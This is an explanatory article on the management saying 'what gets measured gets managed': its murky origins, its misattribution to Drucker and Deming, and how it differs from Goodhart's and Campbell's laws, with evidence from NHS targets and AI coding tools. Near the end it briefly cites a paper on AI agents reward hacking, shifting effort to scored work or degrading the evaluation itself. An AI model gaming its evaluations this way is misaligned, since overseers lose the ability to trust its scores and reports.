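# "What Gets Measured Gets Managed": the Adage and Its Relation to Goodhart's Law

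## Where the saying came from and how it was misquoted

"What gets measured gets managed" is a management saying that means once an organisation starts to record a number about an activity, its staff pay attention to that activity and act on it. Managers, consultants and officials quote it when they argue for collecting data, and they usually credit it to the writer and management consultant Peter Drucker (1909–2005), but nobody has found it in his books. Writers often treat it as the same saying, by the same author, as "what gets measured gets done" and "if you can't measure it, you can't manage it". The three mean different things and appear in print at different dates.

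### Three claims in one saying

People who quote these lines may mean that measuring a thing draws effort to it, that people can't manage what they don't measure, or that organisations should measure more. Often they mean all three, and the advice to measure more seems to follow from the other two claims.

The claim that measuring draws effort does not imply that management is impossible without measurement. Suppose the staff of a telephone call centre attend to whatever their manager counts, so they get through more calls when the manager counts calls. We can't conclude that the manager is unable to improve their courtesy, which nobody counts. The manager can listen in, talk to the staff about what went wrong, and hire kinder people. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. Even if rain always wets the pavement, the pavement may still be wet on a dry day because somebody is washing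 it.

The adage alone does not justify the advice to measure more. If counting a thing draws effort to it, a new count moves effort around, and whether the organisation gains depends on where the effort goes and what work it is taken from. If the number is badly chosen, the same claim is a reason to measure less. The advice also leaves open the questions that, according to Behn (2003) in *Why Measure Performance?*, public agencies have to answer first: what kind of performance to measure, how to measure it, and what to do with the results. The advice looks much stronger to someone who already believes that management without measurement is impossible, which may be why people move so easily from one saying to another.

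### Measure, goal, proxy and target

A *goal* is what the people in charge want, whether or not anyone can count it. In the call centre, the goal is for customers to get their problems solved. A *measure* is a number somebody records about the activity, such as calls answered per hour. A measure becomes a *proxy* when managers use it in place of a goal that is hard to measure directly, for instance when they treat a rise in calls per hour as better service. It becomes a *target* when somebody uses it to decide rewards, punishments or selection, as when the company pays an outside contractor for each call.

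*The rule is simple*, a newspaper column (Caulkin, 2008), points out that a call centre can look highly productive while most of its callers are ringing to complain about poor service. A contractor who is paid for every call has no incentive to improve the service, because better service would mean fewer calls. People can use the same count of calls answered to judge productivity or to pay a contractor. The popular form of Goodhart's law applies when the count becomes a target, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

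Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister described the general pattern in their foreword to Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996). People cannot measure every aspect of progress towards a goal, so they settle for a surrogate that is simple to measure and seems close to it. This goes wrong when the surrogate rises "comfortingly" while performance on the goal itself gets worse.

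These terms also expose an ambiguity in the word "managed". In *The false promise of "what gets measured gets managed"* (2000), Emiliani tried to refute the saying with a truth table, a chart of the conditions under which a compound statement is true. The attempt fails because a truth table can show when an if-then statement would be false, but not whether those conditions hold in any actual firm. But Emiliani also noticed that people who repeat the saying assume that "managed" means managed well, and an example from purchasing challenges that assumption more effectively than the truth table challenges the saying. Many firms judge their buyers on the gap between the budgeted price of materials and the price paid. A buyer with a budget of $1,000 is rated well for spending $900 and badly for spending $1,100, even if market prices have risen since the budget was set. So buyers hide large savings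 on some parts and use them to cover overruns on others, which makes the total look healthy and conceals the cause of the overruns. They are managing the measure without serving the firm's goal of buying well.

### Kelvin and the printed record

The most plausible proposed origin of the saying is a remark by the physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin. In a lecture on electrical units to the Institution of Civil Engineers in London on 3 May 1883, Kelvin said that someone who can measure a thing and express it in numbers knows something about it, but that without numbers "your knowledge is of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". The blog post *Even if you can measure, maybe you still can't manage* (2008) suggested that the consultants' dictum about measuring and managing "seems to derive" from this remark.

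Kelvin's remark resembles the management saying, but it is about knowledge rather than management. The fuller text in Today in Science History's *Measure … and express in numbers* shows that the passage opens with "In physical science", although Kelvin ended it with the much broader "whatever the matter may be". Austin quotes the remark as praise of what he calls informational measurement, which is meant to help people learn, not to change anyone's behaviour. The management saying belongs with what he calls motivational measurement, whose whole purpose is to change what people do. Kelvin's remark leads to "you can't manage it" only if one adds that nobody can manage a thing without knowing it in numbers, which Kelvin did not say. The economist John Kay rejects even the original remark, arguing in *Do not discount what you cannot measure* that the knowledge of Plato, Shakespeare, Austen and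 Darwin was neither meagre nor unsatisfactory.

The vendor blog CopperTree Analytics (2019) reports a belief that the sixteenth-century astronomer Rheticus coined the "measure it, manage it" line. It cites only unnamed people "who have done literature review".

Barry Popik collects early printed uses of popular sayings. In Popik's entry *What gets measured gets managed*, the first dated example of the "can't measure" wording is from 22 August 1982, a century after Kelvin. That day, the *Register-Guard* of Eugene, Oregon, quoted Jim Riggs, an industrial engineer who directed a university productivity centre. Riggs was offering to help local businesses build systems for measuring their output, and used the line to explain why they should want them. In 1984 the line appeared in newspaper pieces by two popular management writers, Chuck Coonradt and Ken Blanchard. Popik also lists an undated book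 by Paul L. Brown that calls the line an "axiom". Writers do not normally call a sentence an axiom the first time anyone uses it, so it was probably common in speech before it appeared in these sources.

"What gets measured gets done" was also old by the time it became famous. Tom Peters, co-author of the business bestseller *In Search of Excellence*, made it the title of a syndicated column in 1986, calling it an "old saw" and the soundest management advice he had heard. *What Gets Measured Gets Done* is a good example of the shift from "measuring draws effort" to "measure more". Peters wanted firms to measure customer satisfaction every month and to base the pay of nearly every employee on it. He also wanted managers to spend no more than 35 percent of their time in the office and companies to hold at least ten small celebrations a month. He asked readers to choose ten more things to quantify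 within thirty days, on the grounds that "even the process of quantification can be quantified".

Of the three wordings, the one with "managed" has the latest known first example. Popik's earliest is from *Fortune* of 24 June 1996, which gave it as the favourite saying of a young executive named Brenneman. Emiliani cites the same article and three more uses by 1999, including a speech that John Browne, the head of British Petroleum, gave at Stanford in May 1997. The line may combine the two older ones, with the first half of "what gets measured gets done" and the verb of "you can't manage it", but this is a guess. Earlier examples may well turn up, since a dated example proves only that a phrase existed by then, and Popik marks the entry as still in progress.

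### Drucker, and a denial that spread

None of these early users of "what gets measured gets managed" mentions Drucker. *Fortune* attributed the line to Brenneman, Emiliani discussed it in 2000 as something senior managers say, and Caulkin called it a platitude in 2008. In Popik's list, the first dated source that credits Drucker with this wording is a blog post of 26 October 2008, almost three years after he died.

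Drucker's name became attached to the "can't measure" wording sooner. Lockwood, in *Operational performance*, cites a 1988 publication for that attribution, and notes that others have credited the line to David Garvin, citing a 1983 work, or to Robert Kaplan and David Norton, citing one from 1996. Riggs's 1982 words predate all of these. Lopez, in *We Manage What We Measure*, tries to correct the record and gives yet another wording as Drucker's "exact quote", with "improve" in place of "manage".

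In *Peter Drucker and Time Sheets*, Ed Kless (2009) reported seeing "if you can't measure it, you can't manage it" attributed to Drucker all over the internet but not finding it anywhere in Drucker's work, and asked readers to send a reference if they had one. Kless did find a passage in *The Practice of Management* (1954) about the reports that employees fill in. Drucker argued that such reports should be tools for the person who writes them and "must never themselves become the measure of his performance".

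Most later writers rely on a denial by Paul Zak, a neuroeconomist who wrote for the Drucker Institute, which looks after Drucker's legacy. In his 2013 article *Measurement Myopia*, Zak describes attributing "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it" to Drucker at a conference. Zach First of the Institute, who was in the room, told him that Drucker had never said it. The article discusses only that sentence and does not mention "What gets measured gets managed".

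Others then stretched the denial to cover both sayings. *Measuring What Matters*, a chapter by Kate Bridges and Michael Woolcock on the limits of quantitative data in a World Bank handbook, opens with "What gets measured gets managed, and what gets measured gets done", states that Drucker never said it, and cites Zak. The anonymous quotation site SayingsNQuotes, under *What gets measured gets managed*, claims that the Drucker Institute "explicitly" disowned the phrase. Both sources are very likely right about Drucker, because nobody has produced a passage where he says it. An informed remark at a conference about a different sentence adds little to that evidence.

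Drucker wanted managers to measure results, but he also held that some of a manager's most important work can't be measured. That second view is incompatible with "if you can't measure it, you can't manage it". Zak quotes *Management: Tasks, Responsibilities, Practices*, where Drucker writes that work implies accountability, a deadline and "the measurement of results", by which he meant feedback on both the work and the plan behind it. Zak also quotes what Drucker told a client, the cable television owner Bob Buford, in 1990. Drucker said that the first role of someone in Buford's position was a personal one, building mutual confidence and creating a community. He said this role "cannot be measured or easily defined" and called it a key function that only Buford could perform.

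### Deming's sentence, cut to its opposite

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming (1900–1993), who taught quality control to Japanese industry after the Second World War, did write the words attributed to him, unlike Drucker, but he was rejecting the idea. In *The New Economics*, he wrote, "It is wrong to suppose that if you can't measure it ...", and ended the sentence by calling the idea "a costly myth". The Deming Institute locates the passage on page 26 of the third edition. Quoting only the middle of the sentence makes Deming appear to endorse the claim he was rejecting.

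John Hunter, who tells this story for the same institute, guesses in *Myth* that the cut version stuck because it sounds right. Deming did press managers to use data, several of his tools depend on it, and people who get only a short introduction to him think of him as a statistician. The trimming explains how Deming got the credit, but not where the line came from. Riggs was using it in an Oregon newspaper eleven years before *The New Economics* came out in 1993, so Deming was answering something managers already said.

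Deming had already argued against the idea in his earlier book *Out of the Crisis*. In a passage quoted in Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, he borrows from the statistician Lloyd Nelson the thought that the most important figures for management are "unknown or unknowable", and that successful managers must still take account of them. Popik reproduces Deming's example of a company that spends $20,000 to train ten people in a special skill. Deming says the company will never know the benefit, and that it paid because it believed the training would be worth the money. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that nobody can manage what nobody measures. Popik also quotes Douglas Hubbard, who warns in *The Failure of Risk Management* that people wrongly credit "you can't manage what you can't measure" to Deming, but still calls it a truism.

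### The "full quotation" and the tracing to Ridgway

A longer version of "what gets measured gets managed" now circulates as the complete and wiser original. It continues "even when it's pointless to measure and manage it", and adds that this holds even if the managing harms the organisation's purpose. The sentence comes from a column by Caulkin, the *Observer*'s management editor, published on 10 February 2008. Caulkin wished that somebody had throttled the saying at birth, but conceded that it was true and complained that people misunderstand it. He introduced the long sentence with the words "The full proposition is" and later called the familiar wording "the truncated version". He quoted nobody as the source of the long sentence, and the column doesn't mention Drucker. In context, Caulkin was spelling out what a platitude leaves unsaid, but a hurried reader could easily think he was reporting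 that a longer original exists.

Several writers have attributed the long sentence to Drucker. Johnny Johnson, a brand strategist, presents it in *Beyond measure* as the "full quotation". His article dates from 2015 or later, since it mentions the mountains that the New Horizons probe found on Pluto. The technology writer Nicholas Carr calls the sentence "the rest of Drucker's remark" on his blog, Rough Type, and uses it to argue briefly that we should not measure some things that we could. When a reader asked for the source, Carr replied that the line must have come from a speech or conversation, since he did not think it was in Drucker's writings. Neither Carr nor Johnson names a work in which Drucker says it.

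Caulkin's next sentences led to a second misattribution. After giving the expanded saying, he mentioned that the academic V. F. Ridgway had written in 1956 about the harm managers do when they reduce their concerns to numbers. Caulkin did not credit Ridgway with the saying, but Bridges and Woolcock describe Caulkin's sentence as a summary of Ridgway's argument. In *The fallacy of "what gets measured gets managed"*, Ness Labs, a newsletter on productivity, writes that the idea "probably originated" in Ridgway's paper and lost its cautious half through repeated retelling. SayingsNQuotes has since changed "probably originated" to "earliest documented usage". In wording, at least, the short version came first, appearing in *Fortune* twelve years before the long one appeared in the *Observer*.

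The evidence that the saying came from Ridgway is that he wrote about a similar subject. The saying does not appear in the lines Ness Labs quotes from him on the side effects of careless measurement, or in the detailed summary of his paper by James R. Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting. Ridgway did discuss Drucker, whose *The Practice of Management* listed areas in which firms should measure themselves, from market standing to public responsibility. He took the list as an example of using several measures at once. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports the closest thing to the saying, Ridgway's point that even when managers introduce a measure purely for information, staff are likely to read it as a definition of what matters in the job. This is a version of the claim that measuring something draws effort to it, and Ridgway meant it as a warning.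 The phrase may be elsewhere in the paper's eight pages, but neither Ness Labs nor Bridges and Woolcock quotes a line that contains it.

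## Whether measuring something gets it managed

Ridgway's 1956 paper is an early attempt to work out how measurement affects an organisation, though it is probably not the source of the saying. In a passage that Ness Labs quotes, Ridgway calls quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" tools and objects only to relying on them without knowing their side effects. He looked at organisations that used a single number, those that used several, and those that combined several into one score.

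### Ridgway's cases

Martin summarises Ridgway's cases of managers relying on a single number. A public employment office rated its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they rushed them and found jobs for very few applicants. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Near the end of the month they picked easy cases to reach eight, and left harder and more urgent ones waiting. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs and maintenance. Ridgway also drew on work about Soviet planning. According to Psych Safety, he reported that Soviet investigators had decided by 1940 that no single measure of a firm's success was adequate.

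Measuring more things is the obvious remedy, but Ridgway objected that somebody still has to balance the measures. In 1954 Drucker listed eight areas, including profitability, innovation, and workers' performance and attitude, and wanted managers to keep a "balanced stress" on all of them. Even with eight separate measures, a plant manager who can raise productivity this year by cutting training must guess whether the gain is worth the later loss.

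The designer of a composite measure decides in advance how much weight each number gets and adds them up, so staff have less reason to neglect one area in order to improve another. But when the Air Force used a composite score, the results included antagonism between crews, lower morale and distorted communication. Ridgway reported no such trouble with a composite that the American Institute of Management used to rank companies' managements, but the institute did not employ the people it ranked.

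These cases are weak evidence about measurement in general. Ridgway mostly collected failures, and he did not estimate how often measures work. Besides recording a number, managers in the clearest cases made it a target by setting a quota or judging people by the result. The cases do support the claim that measuring draws effort, because the staff worked hard at whatever their managers counted. They also show that the organisation may gain little from that effort.

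### Measuring to learn and measuring to motivate

Measurement can cause trouble even without a quota. Ridgway warned that staff may treat figures that managers collect only for information as a guide to what matters, and forty years later Austin explained why they do.

Sales bonuses, merit pay and promotions for whoever has the best figures all depend on motivational measurement. Frederick Taylor, the pioneer of "scientific management", was measuring for information when he found by experiment that labourers shifted more weight in a day if they did not lift their maximum load each time. A print shop also measures for information when it counts its paper to avoid running out. People who measure for information should try not to affect what they are measuring, because the figures are most accurate when everyone behaves as they would if nobody were measuring.

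The same number can serve both purposes. Suppose a software firm records how far each project is behind schedule. A manager can use the figure to decide when to add staff or to find faults in the way the firm develops software, but can also use it to decide which project leader gets the largest raise. The people who set up the system may intend only the first two uses, but they can't control what their successors do with the figures. The project leaders know this, so unless they trust their managers an unusual amount, they will assume that somebody will eventually judge them by the number, and they will start to tailor what they report.

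Managers sometimes compare performance figures to the dials in an aircraft cockpit. Austin replies that the comparison would be more accurate if gremlins operated the wing flaps and fuel supply, and also controlled the dial readings because they feared the pilot would replace them. He sees two ways to avoid such distortion. One is a perfect measure, which people can raise only by doing the job well, though he regards this as a special case. The other is a workplace where using the figures to judge people is unthinkable. Austin's reasoning explains how a measure meant for learning can become one that motivates, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

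### Effort on the work nobody counts

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a well-known formal account of the problem in 1991. When an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, tying pay to the measured tasks gives the employee a reason to take time away from the others. It may therefore be best to tie pay to results only very weakly. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) applies this conclusion to public agencies, which usually have many goals at once.

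An invented example shows how an employer can get more work but less value. A worker spends *m* hours on a task the employer measures and *u* hours on one the employer can't measure. The value of the day's work is √m + √u. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less value than the hour before, so dividing the time between the two tasks produces the most value.

On a flat wage, the worker cares enough about the job to give four hours to each task, and the value is √4 + √4 = 4. When the employer starts paying only for hours on the measured task, the worker spends ten hours on it and none on the other, and the value falls to √10, or about 3.16. The employer's records look excellent because measured effort has risen from four hours to ten and total effort from eight to ten. Splitting the ten hours evenly would have produced a value of about 4.47.

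The result depends on how much the worker was doing before. A worker who gives *x* hours to each task on a flat wage produces a value of 2√x, which is less than √10 when *x* is below 2.5. So in this example, paying for one task gets more value from an idle worker but less from a conscientious one.

It also depends on whether one task is worth anything without the other. Under this formula, ten hours on a single task still produce something. But in an employment office, as Austin points out, interviewing job seekers achieves nothing if the staff never contact any employers.

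### From indicators to action

According to the adage, which doesn't mention pay, measuring something is enough to get it managed. Catasús, Ersson and colleagues (2007) tested that claim directly in *What gets measured gets … on indicating, mobilizing and acting*. They surveyed 109 managers from 41 organisations and found no significant link between having indicators for an issue and acting on it. Their statistical model fitted the answers better when they added a third factor, mobilizing, which roughly means that people in the organisation already talk about the issue and treat it as important. They suggested rewording the adage as "What gets mobilized gets managed, especially if it gets measured".

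A survey of this size could miss a modest effect, and managers' answers may not match what they did. But much larger comparisons from British hospitals suggest the same conclusion.

In 2000 the English government began to enforce maximum waiting times for non-emergency hospital treatment. The limit started at 18 months and was due to fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results, and managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs. Scotland also recorded waiting times and kept a 12-month guarantee, but it did not publish figures for each hospital or punish managers who missed the limit. Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared the two countries before and after the change, using data from 1997 to 2004. Long waits became rarer in England and more common in Scotland.

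*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison between England and Wales, which again differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. Propper, Sutton and colleagues cite an earlier version as also finding that the English targets cut waits. All three countries measured waiting times, so measurement alone can't explain why England did better. The more likely explanation is how the English government used the numbers.

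### Shorter waits and heart attack deaths

Shorter waits are not worthwhile if hospitals achieve them by neglecting something more important. Caulkin thought this had happened in the National Health Service (NHS). In a passage of his 2008 column that Healthcare Economist reprints, he reported that hospitals had cut waiting times while more emergency heart attack patients died, because the deaths "were not tracked and therefore not managed".

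Caulkin was describing *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008), which studied competition between hospitals. From 1991, hospitals had to compete for contracts with the public bodies that bought care for local patients. The government promoted this competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. *Competition and Quality* used these changes to compare hospitals that faced more competition with those that faced less. The 2003 version of the paper measured competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Competition shortened waits but was associated with higher death rates among heart attack patients.

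Hospitals with few rivals in the same system also had their waits measured, so measurement alone can't explain why hospitals with many rivals did worse, but it may explain where those hospitals made cuts. Propper (2018) notes in *Competition in health care* that the contracts covered price and volume, and that waiting times were generally the only aspect of quality they included. Deaths must have been recorded, since researchers were able to count them, but buyers had no comparable figures for each hospital. A hospital could therefore win contracts by shortening its waits, and was unlikely to lose any by giving heart attack patients worse care.

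Caulkin had some basis for his reading, since Propper, Burgess and Gossage conclude that hospitals reduced "unmeasured and unobserved quality" to improve their waiting times. But he left out the pressure that made hospitals choose between quality and waiting times. The researchers were also more careful than he was. Hospital Healthcare (2008) quotes Carol Propper, who led the study, as writing that the incentives of competition "appear to have led" hospitals to concentrate on easily measured work.

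Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked for similar damage from the English waiting-time targets of the 2000s and found little. Relative to Scotland, the average wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. Hospitals admitted about 11 percent more non-emergency patients, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals treated fewer emergencies or sent people home early to make room. Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, a large drop given the average rate of 15.8 percent.

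Some hospitals did manipulate their lists. A hospital could stop counting a patient's waiting time by suspending the patient as unfit or unavailable for treatment, or it could remove the patient from the list. For each additional percentage point of its list at risk of breaching the limit, a hospital suspended about 2 percent more patients and removed about 2.5 percent more. The researchers found no evidence that this harmed anyone's health, but their measures covered only treated patients, so they would miss any harm to patients who were removed and never treated.

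Heart attack patients did worse in one decade and better in the next. Propper, Sutton and colleagues suggest this was partly because long waits were such an obvious problem by 2000 that NHS staff were glad to work on them. The government also gave hospitals more money and announced the limits years ahead, so they had time to reorganise. These explanations are plausible but untested, although the fall in waits remained after the researchers allowed for spending. The first explanation also fits the invented example, where paying for one task helps if people were doing too little of it to begin with.

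### Programmers with a number to double

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI coding tools. The company would judge progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

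The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target. The announcement seems to have had little direct effect, since output rose by only about 10 percent after that date once the researchers had accounted for AI use. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The target may still have contributed, because many developers took up the tools in the months after it was announced. Nobody can tell how much it contributed without a similar company that had the tools but no target.

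The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't inflating the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, and the company filled the gap with automated review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. A manager who watched only the count of merged pull requests would have missed this decline in human review. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that such figures miss many defects and can't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

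A count can also mislead when nobody is trying to inflate it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools made 180 percent more commits (saved bundles of changes) but only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions of the software). The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them.

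Demirer and colleagues blame bottlenecks at the stages where people still do much of the work, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at those stages, so more code can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. This explanation doesn't require anyone to game a target. A manager who used commits as a proxy for finished software would have overestimated the gain sixfold.

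### When measurement helps

English emergency departments offer a good example of a target that helped. The government pressed them hard to treat patients within four hours. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study that estimated the policy cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths by 14 percent. The policy also distorted some medical decisions, as doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to costly hospital beds. The researchers think that the shorter waits saved lives and the extra admissions did not, though they call the evidence for this only "strongly suggestive". If they are right, the target worked because waiting was itself dangerous, so reducing waits helped patients.

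Measuring what people have been neglecting can also help. When the government brought back hospital competition in the mid-2000s, it published far more information about the quality of care. Propper reports in *The White Paper, competition and the NHS* that patients more often went to hospitals with lower death rates, and that quality in the most competitive areas held steady or improved. These results can't all be credited to the published figures, because the government had also fixed prices, so hospitals could no longer attract patients by being cheaper.

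This is the best argument for Tom Peters's advice to measure more. A firm that tracks its costs every week but never asks its customers anything will probably gain from Peters's monthly survey of customer satisfaction. Peters also wanted managers to leave their offices and hold regular celebrations, which would accomplish much of what Catasús and colleagues call mobilizing. His plan to base nearly everyone's pay on the survey is riskier, because staff can raise the satisfaction score by giving customers discounts or begging for good ratings.

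Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, starts from the opposite premise, that managers can't measure what matters. One of his reasons is that costs are usually easier to count than benefits, so managers who pursue efficiency by the numbers tend to just cut costs. Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because a long wait in an emergency department matters and is easy to measure. But it is a sensible assumption for a manager who is about to tie pay to a number, because the manager then has to ask which parts of the job the number leaves out and who will look after them.

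## How Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and metric fixation differ from the saying

Tying pay to a number can draw effort away from unmeasured work and make the number less informative. The economist Charles Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, noticed the second problem in monetary policy.

### Money supply and university audits

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they can't set directly, so many of them set targets for the money supply instead. A country's money supply can be measured in several ways, and each central bank tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart concedes that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have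 weakened them anyway. But he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart stated his law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his paper on the British experience as the first reference to the law. Goodhart describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

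Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the idea with wedding rings. Suppose ring sales predict the number of births a year or so later, and a government restricts the sale of rings to reduce births. Couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation will vanish, even though nobody in this example has a target to meet or a score to inflate. The correlation was real but depended on how people behaved while ring sales were unrestricted.

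The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. She was discussing the "audit explosion" in British universities, the growth of outside scrutiny of teaching, research and administration. She took the label "Goodhart's law" from Keith Hoskin, who had applied it to accountability a year earlier. In her example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second in their degrees, the less that result distinguishes one student from another.

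Goodhart's law is about a relationship between two things, such as money and income, which tends to fail when a government uses one to steer the other. Strathern's version is about a single number, which makes it easier to apply to a school or a hospital. But it leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and doesn't specify what the measure is for. If every student gets an upper second, the grade is useless for ranking them, but it may still be a reliable sign that they have all learned the material.

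### Campbell's two claims and Muller's belief

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, while writing about how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, and journals published it in 1979 and again as Campbell (2011).

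Campbell called these "pessimistic laws", and one of his examples shows how the two differ. Some police departments were judged on their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupts the indicator but need not change how they police. In other cases, the indicator distorted criminal justice itself. Campbell cites research by Skolnick on burglars who got lighter sentences if they confessed to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed.

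Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He stated the laws "at least for the U.S. scene", but reports of Soviet factory quotas made him suspect that the problem was universal. He pointed to Ridgway's 1956 paper for further examples.

Metric fixation, by contrast, is the persistence of certain beliefs among managers despite the harm they cause. The historian Jerry Muller lists these beliefs in *The Argument in a Nutshell*, the first chapter of *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018): that standardised numbers can replace judgement based on experience, that publishing the numbers ensures institutions do their job, and that the best way to motivate staff is to reward and punish them according to the numbers. Muller calls "What gets measured gets done" a cornerstone of this outlook.

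A manager can accept the saying without having metric fixation, for instance by counting complaints to find out what is going wrong and never basing anyone's pay on the count. Muller (2018) approves of measurement for diagnosis, as when police use crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars. Because his definition of metric fixation already includes the harm, nobody can use it to show that metrics are harmful. The English officials who imposed the four-hour limit on emergency departments may have held all the beliefs in the definition, and their target probably saved lives.

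### One school test

Suppose an education authority starts recording each school's results on a yearly reading test. If the saying is right, teachers will spend more time on reading. That may be what the pupils need, and the saying doesn't imply that the scores will become misleading.

Goodhart's law becomes relevant when the authority pays schools for higher scores. Until then, the scores were a fair guide to how well pupils read, because teachers taught reading and the test sampled what pupils had learned. Now teachers can also raise scores by rehearsing the types of question that come up. Scores then rise faster than reading ability, so a high score is weaker evidence that a pupil reads well.

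Campbell's law describes what happens next, and Campbell himself used school tests as an example. In an experiment in Texarkana, schools paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. They argued that raising scores on that test was the agreed goal. Muller writes that teachers and principals in many cities altered pupils' answers after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 raised the stakes of testing in American schools.

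Teaching can suffer even if nobody cheats. Muller describes teachers who neglect the untested parts of English and maths, and whole subjects such as music and civics. If a school drops music to spend more time teaching reading honestly, its reading score is still an accurate measure of reading. Goodhart's law applies if the authority's goal was a good education, but not if it was only good reading. Campbell's second claim, that an indicator tends to distort the process it is meant to monitor, holds in both cases.

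An official with metric fixation would look at all this and order more tests and bigger bonuses.

The saying can also hold where Goodhart's law doesn't. For example, a teacher sets a short quiz, finds that half the class can't add fractions, spends the next lesson on fractions and sets fresh questions a week later. The scores go up because the pupils can now add fractions. The quiz has directed the teacher's effort, and it is still as good a measure as before because nobody gains by raising the scores in any other way. On Austin's account, this lasts only while the teacher trusts the school not to judge staff by the quizzes.

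Goodhart's law can also hold when nobody shifts effort towards the measure. Suppose a university admits the applicants with the best school grades, and the applicants do nothing differently as a result. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that easier classes produce higher grades, so the university may end up choosing students who care more about their grades than about learning. The grades have then become a worse guide to who will do well. So neither the saying nor Goodhart's law implies the other.

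*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI, uses Goodhart's and Campbell's names differently. Its "Goodhart regime" covers cases where an agent moves effort from unscored work to scored work, which is closer to the saying and to Holmström and Milgrom's model. Its "Campbell regime" covers cases where the agent degrades the evaluation itself.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

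Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal:

- *Regressional*: anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the best player is unlikely to be the tallest.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another way high in the atmosphere.
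- *Causal*: somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who improves pupils' grades by editing them has taught them nothing.
- *Adversarial*: people with goals of their own exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in the adversarial group. Cheating and gaming, which people usually have in mind when they quote Goodhart's law, also belong there. The other three mechanisms can operate even if the people being measured don't know it.

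The breakdown Goodhart described may have had more than one cause. Banks and their customers probably changed their behaviour when policy changed. Each central bank had also picked the measure of money with the steadiest record, and some of that steadiness was probably luck. In that case, the relationship would have weakened somewhat even if the central bank had never acted on it.

### A score of 4

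The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it can be fairly harmless. Suppose a pupil's test score is *M* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is the pupil's reading ability and *E* is the error from good or bad luck on the day. *G* and *E* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, and ability accounts for half of it. On average, then, half of any score is ability and half is luck. For a pupil with score *m*, the expected ability is

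m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)) = m × 1/2.

A pupil who scores 4 therefore has an expected ability of 2, half the score, and a pupil who scores 3 has an expected ability of 1.5. A school that wants the better reader should still choose the pupil who scored 4, and it will be right about 69 percent of the time.

Stricter selection also continues to raise the average ability of the pupils chosen, from about 1.9 for the top 1 percent of scorers to about 2.4 for the top 0.1 percent. But the correlation between score and ability drops from 0.71 among all pupils to about 0.30 within the top 1 percent. Strathern's sentence is half right here, because the score has become a poor measure of the differences between top pupils but still works for choosing pupils.

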